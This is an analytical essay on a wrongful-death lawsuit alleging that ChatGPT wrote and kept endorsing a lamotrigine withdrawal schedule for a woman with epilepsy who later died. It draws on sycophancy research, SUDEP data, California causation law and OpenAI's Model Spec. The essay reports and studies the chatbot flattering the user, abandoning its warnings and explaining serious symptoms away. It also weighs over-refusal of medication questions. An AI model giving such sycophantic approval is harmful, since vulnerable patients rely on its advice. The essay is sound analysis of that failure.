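Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the situation is. Adapting the disclaimer is a more convincing idea than including one in every answer. A user who sees the same sentence after every question about vitamins or hay fever will probably learn to skip it, and may then skip it when the situation is serious.

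The rest of the conversation also has to be consistent with the warning. If ChatGPT had urged Wan to call her clinic and then revised her schedule when she asked again, the new schedule would have implied that the call could wait.

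## Whether a reassuring chatbot changes decisions, and what caused this death

ChatGPT warned Wan less often over time but kept approving her plan. That failure caused her death only if ChatGPT's answers changed what she did and taking less lamotrigine led to her death. Research on sycophancy is relevant to the first condition, and research on epilepsy to the second.

### How training rewards agreement

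Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. They then adjust it using people's judgements, typically by showing raters two answers to the same question and asking them to choose the better one. They train a second program, the reward model, on thousands of these choices to predict which answer a rater would prefer, and adjust the chatbot until its answers score highly.

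This can produce flattery even if nobody asks for it. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable answer 55 times in 100. The reward model then learns to score agreement slightly higher. A chatbot trained to maximise that score may agree far more than 55 per cent of the time, because agreement raises the score a little in every conversation.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, another AI company, looked for this preference in about 15,000 pairs of answers that people had rated. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Raters also valued truth, but they sometimes chose a well-written answer that endorsed a user's mistake over a correct one. This problem is especially likely in medicine, because a rater without medical training can judge whether an answer about an epilepsy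 drug is kind and clear far more easily than whether it is right.

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows how quickly sycophancy can appear. OpenAI released the update in late April 2025 and began removing it within days. The company later said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Before release, some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the formal tests looked good, users in a trial liked the update, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy.

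The BBC reported at the time that one user claimed ChatGPT had replied "I am so proud of you" when they told it about stopping their medication. If that account is accurate, an example of ChatGPT praising this kind of decision was public almost nine months before Wan began her taper.

Long conversations add to the problem. A language model writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. Once that text contains a schedule, reasons for following it and several rounds of praise, a reply that continues the plan fits better than one that reverses it. Laban and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave models the same tasks either all at once or spread over several messages. Spreading them out reduced performance by 39 per cent on average, partly because the models made assumptions early and relied on them too heavily.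 The tasks included programming and arithmetic but not medical advice. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade".

### How approval affects people

The *Science* study that Business Standard cites is the largest test of these effects discussed in the commentary on Wan's death. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, approved of what a user had done or planned to do. They tested the models on 3,027 requests for general advice, 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts (including self-harm and irresponsible behaviour) and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum's readers had judged the poster to be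 in the wrong.

On the general questions, people approved 39 per cent of the time and the models about 87 per cent. The models approved of the user's behaviour in 51 per cent of the Reddit cases and 47 per cent of the harmful cases.

The widely quoted figure of 49 per cent appears to be the average of these three results, which would make it a difference in percentage points. On the general questions, the rate was about 87 per cent for the models and 39 per cent for people, a much wider gap than "49 per cent more often" suggests. But the Reddit result depends heavily on how the researchers chose the posts, because they left out everyone whom readers had supported, which set the human rate at zero.

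These rates also exclude answers that took no clear side. For the harmful acts, the median model explicitly approved or disapproved in 1,432 of its 6,560 answers, so explicit approval made up roughly a tenth of all answers. The other answers may still do harm, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read a neutral reply as approval. If a patient asks for a schedule and the chatbot writes one without comment, she may reasonably take that as encouragement.

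The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test how approval affects the person who receives it. In two, volunteers imagined themselves in a dispute where readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the other, people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with an approving or critical chatbot over eight exchanges. Everyone then rated, from one to seven, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or repair the relationship. The table compares people who received approval with those who received criticism.

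| Experiment | People | Feeling of being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.45 points lower (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | 1.53 points higher (43%) | 1.03 points lower (21%) |
| Real dispute, discussed in a live chat | 800 | 1.04 points higher (25%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

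The effect was smallest in the live chat, the setting closest to ordinary use, but still considerable for a conversation of eight exchanges. The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, so some of the effect may have come from criticism making people less sure of themselves.

People who believed an AI had written a reply trusted it less than those who believed a person had, but it influenced them just as much. This weakens the suggestion that Wan's knowledge of machine learning protected her. A friendly tone made no significant difference to how right people felt, so they seem to have been persuaded mostly by the approval itself.

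Participants also rated the approving replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality, and said they were more likely to return to the chatbot that wrote them. A company that wants people to keep using its product therefore has a commercial incentive to tolerate sycophancy. The parents would need OpenAI's internal records to show that the company acted on that incentive.

None of the experiments involved medicine. The participants were English speakers in the United States discussing fairly low-stakes disputes. They wrote a letter to the other person during the study, but otherwise the researchers measured only opinions and intentions. Wan was writing in Chinese, over several weeks, about a drug she already wanted to reduce. Her isolation and her deadline may have made her easier to influence than the participants, or she may have been determined enough to go ahead whatever ChatGPT replied.

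### Warmer models and medical mistakes

The *Nature* study is about the accuracy of what chatbots write. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) started with five models, including GPT-4o. They took real conversations, rewrote the chatbot's replies to sound warmer while trying to keep the content the same, and trained each model further on the result. They then asked the original and warm versions the same questions: 500 each on general knowledge, common falsehoods and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy theories.

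The warm versions gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often than the originals on average, and 8.6 points more often on the medical questions. The average gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. When the user stated a false belief, the warm versions' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The paper's summary gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points, which probably reflects particular models in the harder conditions.

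To check whether any extra training would have reduced accuracy in the same way, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models to sound cold and direct. The cold models were about as accurate as the originals, and in some cases more so. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests could easily have missed the problem.

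Benjamin Schenk, the family's lawyer, says that ChatGPT used the information people gave it to present itself as a "comforting and knowledgeable and warm guide", according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026). The two studies suggest that warmth may be dangerous mainly because it changes the content of the answers. A friendly tone did not make approval more persuasive in the experiments on people, but training models to be friendly made them give mistaken approval more often. However, the researchers made the warm GPT-4o themselves, so its error rate does not measure that of the version Wan used. The medical questions they tested also had one right answer, whereas Wan was asking for judgements about her own symptoms.

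A sycophantic model can carry out a request that it has the medical knowledge to reject. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write notes advising people to replace a medicine with a supposedly safer one, which was really the same medicine under another name. The models could match the two names when asked directly, but the GPT models still wrote the misleading note every time. When told that they could refuse and should recall the facts first, the GPT models refused and gave the correct reason in 94 per cent of cases.

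Wan kept returning to her worries, so the effect of persistence is also relevant. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous and colleagues challenged the answers that GPT-4o and two other companies' models gave to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers to agree with the challenge in 58 per cent of cases. Most of those changes replaced a wrong answer with a right one, but in about 15 per cent of all cases the model abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. Models that had given in once usually continued to do so as the challenges went on, which suggests that a user can sometimes get a model to drop a cautious answer by repeating an objection.

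OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6 per cent of prompts designed to provoke them, compared with 14.5 per cent for GPT-4o. The company ran these tests itself, and they did not reproduce weeks of conversation with a worried patient. But they show that OpenAI could measure sycophancy and knew that GPT-4o performed worse than its replacement. All of these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so they are useful for judging GPT-4o, but newer models may behave quite differently.

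### California's test of causation

Under California law, a defendant's conduct legally caused a harm if it was a "substantial factor" in bringing it about. The state's standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. In most cases, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

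The state's Supreme Court endorsed this wording in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a case about a 12-year-old boy who drowned on an outing with his neighbours. The jury found that the neighbours had been careless, but that this was not the "proximate" cause of his death. The court held that this older term could mislead jurors into looking for the cause nearest to the death in time or place. The change helps Wan's parents, because her own decisions and her epilepsy were closer to her death than anything OpenAI's engineers did.

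To decide whether the harm would have happened anyway, the jury has to imagine events without the defendant's fault, which here means imagining that ChatGPT had responded properly. The parents do not have to show that their daughter would have lived if chatbots had never existed. On their design claim, they could ask jurors to imagine that ChatGPT had responded to her gaps in awareness by refusing to discuss the schedule and telling her to contact her clinic urgently.

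The parents have to prove causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not. Suppose jurors think it 60 per cent likely that ChatGPT changed what Wan did, and 60 per cent likely that the withdrawal killed her. If the two questions are independent, the probability that ChatGPT caused the death in this way is only 36 per cent (0.6 × 0.6). Juries don't usually calculate like this, but the parents have to establish both points, so OpenAI can win by casting enough doubt on either.

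### Whether ChatGPT changed what Wan did

The wish to take less lamotrigine was Wan's own, as was the earlier idea of cutting up her antidepressant pills in secret. OpenAI can use both to argue that she would have changed her medicines without encouragement.

But Wan made several decisions over about four weeks, and ChatGPT may have affected some much more than others. She had to decide whether to start the drug, whether to tell her doctors, whether to continue after the first symptoms and whether to stop completely. A jury could find that she would have started anyway, but that a firm warning would have made her stop when she found herself in bed with no memory of getting there.

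The lawsuit also alleges that ChatGPT sped up the reductions after writing the original schedule, according to WPXI. If ChatGPT suggested the faster pace unprompted, OpenAI could hardly say that ChatGPT had only followed Wan's wishes. If Wan asked for it, that would support OpenAI's account of a determined user, but the company would still have to explain why ChatGPT provided it.

The parents' best evidence on this point is probably the exchange near the end, when Wan asked whether she should go back on lamotrigine, which was the safer course, and ChatGPT told her to stay off it. If ChatGPT had simply been agreeing with her latest idea, it would have supported a return to treatment. Its answer kept to the plan it had already helped to make, so Wan can't have been the only source of support for that plan at that stage.

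That exchange is hard to rely on because it came so late. Patients who have stopped lamotrigine may have to restart it slowly, under a doctor's supervision, because a high starting dose can cause a dangerous rash. OpenAI could argue that even a correct answer at that point would not have restored her protection in time. The parents could reply that the correct answer was to send her for urgent medical help, because doctors had other ways to control her seizures.

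Her chat history may also show roughly how much ChatGPT's answers influenced her. ChatGPT occasionally advised her to talk to her doctors, so experts could compare what she did after those answers with what she did after reassuring ones. If she delayed a reduction after cautious advice and resumed after reassurance, that would be good evidence of influence. If she acted the same way after both, OpenAI could argue that more warnings would have changed nothing. The comparison would be imperfect because her questions and symptoms also changed from day to day.

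A widow lost *Motus v. Pfizer* (2004) because of a similar gap in the evidence. She claimed that Pfizer should have warned that its antidepressant could increase the risk of suicide. The Ninth Circuit, applying California law, upheld judgment for the company because she had not shown that a better warning would have changed the doctor's decision to prescribe the drug. Wan's parents are in a stronger position because their daughter repeatedly asked whether the plan was safe. But she cannot testify, so a jury will have to use her messages and past behaviour to infer what she would have done.

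Experts could run Wan's conversations through a safer chatbot and show that it would have told her to call her clinic, but they cannot test how she would have responded. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues cannot show that either. They make it more believable that approval could strengthen someone's confidence in a bad decision, but an average change among 800 people does not show whether any particular participant would have changed their mind.

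### What SUDEP is

SUDEP is the sudden death of a person with epilepsy that is not explained by injury, drowning or a prolonged seizure, and for which an autopsy finds no other cause. It kills roughly one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy each year. Doctors can diagnose it without evidence that the person had a seizure just before dying. Harrison Dupré writes that Wan died of a seizure, which may well be right but goes further than the cause the medical examiner recorded.

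Some of the best evidence about how SUDEP happens comes from patients who died while hospitals were monitoring their brain activity. *Incidence and Mechanisms of Cardiorespiratory Arrests in Epilepsy Monitoring Units* (Ryvlin and colleagues, 2013) examined 16 such deaths. In the ten with adequate recordings, the patient had just had a generalised tonic-clonic seizure, in which the whole body stiffens and jerks. The patient's breathing then failed, and the heart stopped. Hospitals often reduce patients' medicines during this monitoring to record seizures, and the researchers thought this might have added to the danger.

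Frequent convulsions are the most important known risk factor for sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP). *Clinical Risk Factors in SUDEP* (Sveinsson et al., 2020) compared 255 people in Sweden who died of SUDEP with more than 1,000 other people with epilepsy. A tonic-clonic seizure in the previous year was associated with a 27-fold higher risk. People who had only other types of seizure did not have a clearly higher risk. Living alone was associated with a fivefold increase, perhaps because nobody was there to turn the person over or call for help.

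The type of seizure Wan had therefore matters. A seizure that affects only part of the brain can cause gaps in awareness, but it is less dangerous in this respect unless it spreads. Her medical records should show whether, and how often, she had convulsions while taking lamotrigine. If convulsions returned or became more frequent after she began the taper, the case for blaming the withdrawal would be much stronger.

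### Whether the withdrawal caused her death

The most direct evidence from clinical trials comes from Ryvlin and colleagues (2011), who combined 112 trials in which patients with hard-to-control seizures received either an additional epilepsy drug or a placebo. There were 6.9 SUDEP deaths per 1,000 patients per year on the placebo and 0.9 on effective doses of the drug. Because the trials assigned patients at random, other differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the gap. But the comparison is based on only about 20 deaths, and adding a drug is not quite the reverse of stopping a long-term one.

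Sveinsson and colleagues looked more directly at missed medicine in *Pharmacologic Treatment and SUDEP Risk* (2020). The odds of SUDEP were 2.75 times as high among patients whose records mentioned that they had not been taking their medicines as prescribed, though the confidence interval was wide (1.58 to 4.78).

A court may consider whether a risk more than doubled. If stopping a drug multiplies the risk of death by R, then (R − 1) ÷ R of the deaths after stopping would not otherwise have happened. When R is 2, that share is half. *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995) concerned birth defects and a drug for nausea in pregnancy. The Ninth Circuit applied California law and held that plaintiffs who relied on group statistics had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk.

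Because SUDEP is rare, the Swedish figure of 2.75 can stand in for R. It gives a share of about 64 per cent, which would favour Wan's parents. The share falls to 37 per cent at the lower end of the range and rises to 79 per cent at the upper end. Wan's own risk may have been higher than the study's figure, because she allegedly stopped lamotrigine altogether, while the study included patients with many kinds of lapse. But people who miss their medicine may also differ in other ways that make SUDEP more likely, in which case the figure overstates the effect of missing it.

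These figures cannot show whether stopping her medicine caused Wan's death. Suppose that 40 out of 100,000 patients like Wan would die in a month while taking their medicine, and 120 would die in a month after stopping it. Stopping would account for 80 of the 120 deaths, but the statistics could not identify which 80, and Wan could have been one of the 40 who would have died anyway. Only evidence about her own body and her last weeks can make either possibility more likely.

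The drug level in her blood is the clearest evidence of that kind. According to EconoTimes, the complaint reports 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre, about a fifth of the lowest figure in the laboratory range of 3 to 14. This supports the claim that she had reduced the medicine, which her messages alone could not prove.

The low lamotrigine level does not establish why Wan died. Drug levels can change after death, and nobody found her for about two days. Laboratory ranges are also only a general guide, because some patients do well on lower levels than others. A blood test from a period when lamotrigine was controlling her seizures would be a better comparison. Opeskin and colleagues (1999) found no clear difference in drug levels between cases of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP) and people with epilepsy who had died of other causes. A low level is therefore consistent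 with SUDEP but does not by itself show that missing medicine caused a death.

The timing strengthens the parents' case, because the new gaps in awareness began within days of the first reduction. But Wan had still been having a few seizures a month on lamotrigine, so she was already at risk, and she appears to have lived alone. She was also under great stress and sleeping badly, and lack of sleep can bring on seizures, though the poor sleep might itself have been an effect of withdrawal.

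Law360 reports the parents' claim that lamotrigine was keeping their daughter alive. The other claim, that the taper contributed to her death, is easier to prove and is enough for the substantial-factor test. OpenAI would not avoid liability just by showing that epilepsy was also a cause, because a jury can find more than one substantial factor. It also could not defend itself by arguing that a healthier user would have survived the same advice, because defendants in California are responsible for the harm they cause to unusually vulnerable people.

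The parents would normally need a medical expert to say that the withdrawal probably caused the death. In *Cooper v. Takeda* (2015), a case about a diabetes drug and bladder cancer, a California appeals court held that an expert did not have to exclude every other conceivable cause. The expert would still have to address alternatives with real evidence behind them, and Wan's remaining seizures are an obvious one. The table lists what each side would look for.

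| Question | Evidence that would help the parents | Evidence that would help OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Would Wan have started without ChatGPT's approval? | Messages in which she waited for its approval before acting | Notes or searches about stopping that came before her conversations with ChatGPT |
| Would a firm warning have stopped her? | Pauses or second thoughts after cautious answers | Reductions that went ahead after cautious answers |
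| Did she follow ChatGPT's plan? | Leftover pills and pharmacy records that match the plan | Signs that she reduced the drug faster than ChatGPT had suggested |
| Did the withdrawal cause a fatal seizure? | More frequent or more severe seizures after 16 January, or signs of a convulsion at death | Equally severe seizures while she was taking the full dose, or autopsy findings that suggest another cause |

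The parents' case also depends on when ChatGPT should have responded differently. California courts do not usually compensate a family for the loss of a chance of survival if the patient would probably have died anyway. In *Bromme v. Pavitt* (1992), a woman died of cancer after her doctor allegedly failed to diagnose it. An appeals court held that her husband could recover damages only for carelessness that occurred while proper care would probably still have saved her. If Wan's parents relied only on ChatGPT's reply about her headache on 11 February, they would have to show that urgent help that night would probably have prevented her death. A warning in January, when she first reported gaps in her awareness, would have given her doctors much more time to get her back on treatment.

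## Whether chatbots should refuse questions about medication

Warning a patient and refusing to discuss her medicine are separate choices, and a chatbot can do either without the other. Wan's parents want firmer restrictions. They object that OpenAI's Model Spec has a firm rule against reproducing copyrighted text but only a default on medical advice.

### Firm rules and defaults in early 2026

The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives each of its instructions one of five levels of authority. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level.

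| Level | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | Do not reproduce copyrighted text such as song lyrics |
| System | Only OpenAI | No erotica or extreme gore outside suitable contexts |
| Developer | Businesses and programmers who build on the model | Give information on medicine, law and money without regulated advice |
| User | Users too, if they ask explicitly | Be supportive when someone discusses their mental health |
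| Guideline | Users too, even by implication | Avoid swearing |

The version of the Model Spec in force when Wan began her taper dated from 18 December 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) described that update as a set of principles for users aged 13 to 17, and the table's rules for adults appear unchanged.

The parents are therefore right that the copyright rule outranks the medical one. But a patient using ChatGPT could not switch off the medical rule, contrary to what Colliander's account of the complaint suggests. A developer could, for example in an app for doctors. OpenAI itself sometimes acts as the developer in ChatGPT, but there is no public evidence that it lifted the rule there.

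Under OpenAI's rule, the model should inform users without giving "definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional", and should add a short disclaimer or suggest professional help. In OpenAI's example of a user who gets dizzy on standing up, a good answer explains the common causes and when to see a doctor, while a bad one tells the user which condition they have. In a similar example about buying shares, a bare refusal also counts as a bad answer. OpenAI had therefore considered refusing such questions and decided against it.

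By this standard, ChatGPT's alleged answers to Wan repeatedly broke OpenAI's rule. A personal schedule for stopping a prescribed drug is definitive advice, and calling a gap in her awareness a "low-power mode" was in effect a diagnosis that was probably wrong.

The chatbot may also have been subject to a root rule under which the model should try to prevent imminent harm and avoid advice that could cause immediate physical injury if it were wrong. OpenAI's examples include a gas leak, a chainsaw and a smoking pan, all dangers that almost anyone would recognise. The danger of a drug withdrawal, by contrast, builds over weeks, and each day's reduction might not look like an emergency. Once Wan reported the gap in her awareness, the danger was arguably immediate, but recognising it took some medical knowledge.

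Another instruction addresses the way caution faded in her conversations. The model should not let its own earlier messages influence how it interprets higher-level rules, so having written a schedule was no reason to keep defending it. However, OpenAI also warns that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the system cuts it and favours the newest and most relevant parts. This could remove an early warning but keep the latest schedule. OpenAI's records might show whether this happened in Wan's conversations.

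### Whether a firmer rule would have helped

Moving medical advice to the root level would not by itself have changed what ChatGPT wrote. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models do not fully follow the Spec, which usually describes behaviour OpenAI expects to achieve within about three months. Training can lag behind the text, teach the wrong behaviour by accident or miss situations that arise only once millions of people use a model. GPT-4o was 20 months old when Wan began her taper, and it had already failed to follow the weaker rule.

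This weakens the parents' comparison as an explanation of her death but gives them another argument. OpenAI writes that a public target helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". If the chat history is accurate, the advice to Wan was a bug by the company's own definition. A company's internal rules do not set the legal standard of care, but a jury can treat them as evidence of what the company thought was safe and achievable.

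OpenAI has a good reason to let some developers override the medical rule. A hospital might want a tool that gives neurologists direct answers about withdrawing a drug, and a root rule would prevent that. A system-level rule would suit both the public and clinicians. OpenAI could forbid personal withdrawal plans in ChatGPT, where no user or outside developer could lift the ban, and still allow them in a product for clinicians.

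A rule can be firm without forbidding much. For example, a firm rule could require ChatGPT to send a patient with possible seizures to her clinic every time, but still let it explain what her medicine does. The copyright rule already works this way, since ChatGPT should decline to print a song's lyrics but can offer to discuss the song's themes. The parents' comparison therefore supports a rule that ChatGPT follows even when users keep pressing it, but gives much less support to a ban on discussing medicines.

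Sam Nelson's case shows a risk of answering such questions. According to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son*, his parents link the end of ChatGPT's refusals to an updated Model Spec, which instructed the chatbot to inform people about subjects such as drug use without influencing them. That principle is sensible for political arguments, where few people want a chatbot to steer them, but a patient who is about to stop a necessary drug on her own needs someone to try to change her mind.

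### What the text requires since 29 October 2026

OpenAI published a reorganised Model Spec two days after Wan's parents sued, almost certainly too soon for the lawsuit to have caused it. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that smarter models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. The guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

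Two of the five core values in OpenAI's updated Model Spec bear directly on medicines. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of what the model does, and care includes following the relevant professional norms. The update also adds guidance on using earlier conversations and memories to understand what a person wants.

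A model that followed all this would have answered Wan very differently. Stopping an epilepsy drug can foreseeably cause more frequent seizures, and the professional norm is to leave that decision to the patient and her doctor. The guidance on context mainly concerns people's intentions and preferences, but a model that used context well would also connect a memory gap with the epilepsy she had mentioned.

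But these are general principles, and none of the reported changes creates a firm rule about medical advice. Newsroom America describes the guidance on social norms as a default. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the levels of authority basically unchanged. He also thinks OpenAI now puts less emphasis on physical harm when it explains what root rules are for, and he considers this a mistake. The parents' contrast with copyright probably still holds.

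On Mowshowitz's reading, OpenAI wants its models to warn people who are making a mistake and then let them make it. The new text criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", which describes sycophancy, and is equally critical of one that privately decides what someone really wants. A model following this approach would plainly warn a patient like Wan and respect her right to decide.

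A chatbot can respect a user's decision to stop a medicine without writing a schedule for stopping, just as a pharmacist can accept that a customer is free to stop and still decline to plan it for her. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not show what the model should do in difficult cases. The most important difficult case here is an adult who has heard the warning, disagrees with it and asks again.

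### How many people would lose answers

In January 2026 OpenAI said more than 230 million people asked ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. Its report that month, *AI as a Healthcare Ally*, put the number asking about healthcare at more than 40 million a day. About seven in ten health conversations took place outside normal clinic hours, and nearly 600,000 messages a week came from parts of the United States far from a hospital. These are the company's own counts, and many of the questions must have been about diet, exercise or insurance. Even so, refusing medication questions would affect very many people, often when no clinic is open.

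OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, nine days before Wan's parents say the taper began. It is a separate area of ChatGPT with its own memory. At launch, users could connect Apple Health and several wellness apps, and those in the United States could add their medical records. OpenAI said it would not use these conversations to train its main models and that more than 260 doctors had helped develop the product. It said ChatGPT Health was intended to support medical care, not for diagnosis or treatment.

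Access to medical records could make a chatbot's answers about medicines safer. Its answers could take into account a diagnosis of epilepsy, a list of drugs that had failed and a doctor's reason for the current prescription, even if the patient mentioned none of them. But access could also make a wrong answer more persuasive, because the patient would know that the chatbot had her records. Reports of Wan's case describe ordinary ChatGPT conversations, so the case is not evidence about ChatGPT Health. Nelson's parents have asked for a pause on ChatGPT Health until scientific testing and independent oversight have shown that it is safe, Engadget reports.

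### How good the advice is, and who uses it

Tests of AI working alone suggest that medical knowledge is no longer the main obstacle. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that reaches a diagnosis by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 per cent for generalist physicians with access to reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

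That is a large advantage, but the researchers simulated the cases, and no patient took part. The system could order a test and receive the result, whereas Wan declined her blood test. Diagnosing correctly from good evidence is also a different skill from persuading a frightened person to ring her doctor.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026), a study led by the University of Oxford and published in *Nature Medicine*, tested how ordinary people use chatbots to assess symptoms and decide what to do. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors. Each person had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models, including GPT-4o, or whatever source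 they would normally use at home.

When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3 per cent. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2 per cent. People who were not assigned a chatbot named a relevant condition in 47 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care about as often as those who were.

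In the conversations, participants often left out important symptoms, and when a model did suggest the right condition, they did not always recognise it. Two people described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the chatbot advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency help. Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients, which performed better than the real participants and did not predict where those participants would fail. A company that tests its chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore overestimate its safety.

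The participants were real users, but they were acting out a short scenario and had no illness of their own to worry about. Wan's problem was also different, because she reported her symptoms in great detail and ChatGPT explained them away. The study is better evidence that general information may not be enough, since many people cannot apply it to their own case.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) reports an independent test of ChatGPT Health done within weeks of its launch. The researchers used 60 cases written by clinicians and presented each in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race and sex. They then compared the 960 answers with doctors' judgements of how urgently each patient needed care. ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies such as a stroke, but it underestimated the urgency in 52 per cent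 of its answers about emergencies. It told some patients who needed a hospital at once to see a doctor within a day or two.

In some versions, a friend or relative played down the symptoms, which in borderline cases made ChatGPT Health much more likely to change its recommendation, usually towards less urgent care. Wan's conversations were also full of reassurance, most of it from ChatGPT. If one sentence from a relative can lower the chatbot's estimate of the danger, weeks of optimistic explanations might do so too.

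OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect how people normally use the product. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure in the assessment of consumer health AI* (2026) gives that objection some support. It repeated part of the test on five other models and found that they did better when they could answer patients in ordinary language than when they had to choose from four options. The 52 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails in normal use, although the effect of a relative's reassurance remains worrying. In both tests, researchers wrote the patients' messages.

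The best evidence of benefit comes from a study in which clinicians used the AI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) examined 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Some clinicians had an AI tool that checked their notes during the visit and interrupted them if it found a serious problem. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. There was no statistically significant difference in how many patients later reported feeling better.

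OpenAI helped run the study, so it had an interest in the result. The tool used GPT-4o, the same model that allegedly produced Wan's withdrawal plan. In Nairobi, each suggestion was read by a clinician who had seen the patient and could reject it, whereas the patient in Seattle asked ChatGPT directly and was the only person who read its suggestions.

### How newer models answer

OpenAI's own tests show a clear improvement since GPT-4o. In May 2025 the company published HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by 262 doctors. The criteria reward behaviour such as recognising an emergency or asking for missing information. GPT-4o scored 32 per cent. GPT-5, released three months after HealthBench, scored 67 per cent when it reasoned before answering. The models OpenAI sells in December 2026 are at least a generation newer.

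OpenAI has also changed how it trains models to handle dangerous requests. Older models learned mainly to decide whether a request was acceptable, then comply or refuse. For GPT-5, the company introduced "safe completions", a training method that focuses on the safety of the answer instead of the question. The model can then give the safe part of an answer and leave out the rest. If a patient wants to stop taking a medicine, the model could explain the danger and offer to help her contact her clinic, without giving her a schedule for stopping.

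The average HealthBench conversation has between two and three messages, so a high score is weak evidence of how a model will answer the thousandth message from a user who keeps asking for reassurance. No one appears to have published a test of current models on anything like Wan's last four weeks. Such a test would have to include real patients, because Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients can give misleading results. The patients would have to consent, and clinicians would have to be ready to step in.

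### What a refusal withholds

Many patients have good reasons to ask about stopping an epilepsy drug. In a British trial published by the Medical Research Council's drug withdrawal study group in 1991, doctors randomly assigned 1,013 people who had been free of seizures for at least two years to continue treatment or withdraw from it slowly. Over the next two years, 78 per cent of those who continued and 59 per cent of those who withdrew had no seizures. Some patients would reasonably accept the added risk of supervised withdrawal to be free of side effects.

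Wan differed from those patients because lamotrigine had not stopped her seizures. The trial still shows how much the safety of stopping depends on the individual. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the subject keeps that fact from people who could raise it with their doctors, and from people who wrongly assume that stopping is safe.

Leaving out something important is also a common way for medical AI to do harm. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 31 language models on 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Some models made recommendations that could cause severe harm in up to 22 per cent of cases. About three-quarters of the errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test the patient needed. The models were advising doctors, so the figure does not measure how often a refusal would injure a patient, but it is a good reason not to assume that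 saying less is safer.

### Four ways to answer the same patient

A woman with epilepsy might tell a chatbot that her seizure medicine makes her slow, that she has a job interview in three weeks, and that she wants to stop taking it. A company could choose among four policies for handling such a message.

| Policy | What the chatbot does | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | Declines to discuss prescription medicines | It cannot write a dangerous plan or offer false comfort | She may not learn that stopping can bring on seizures, and may stop suddenly or ask elsewhere |
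| General information only | Explains what the drug does, its side effects and the danger of stopping | She gets accurate facts at any hour | She has to work out for herself what the facts mean for her |
| Information with firm referral | Adds clear advice not to change the medicine alone, and helps her contact the prescriber | Someone who knows her history can look for a safer solution | It depends on her reaching a prescriber and being willing to listen |
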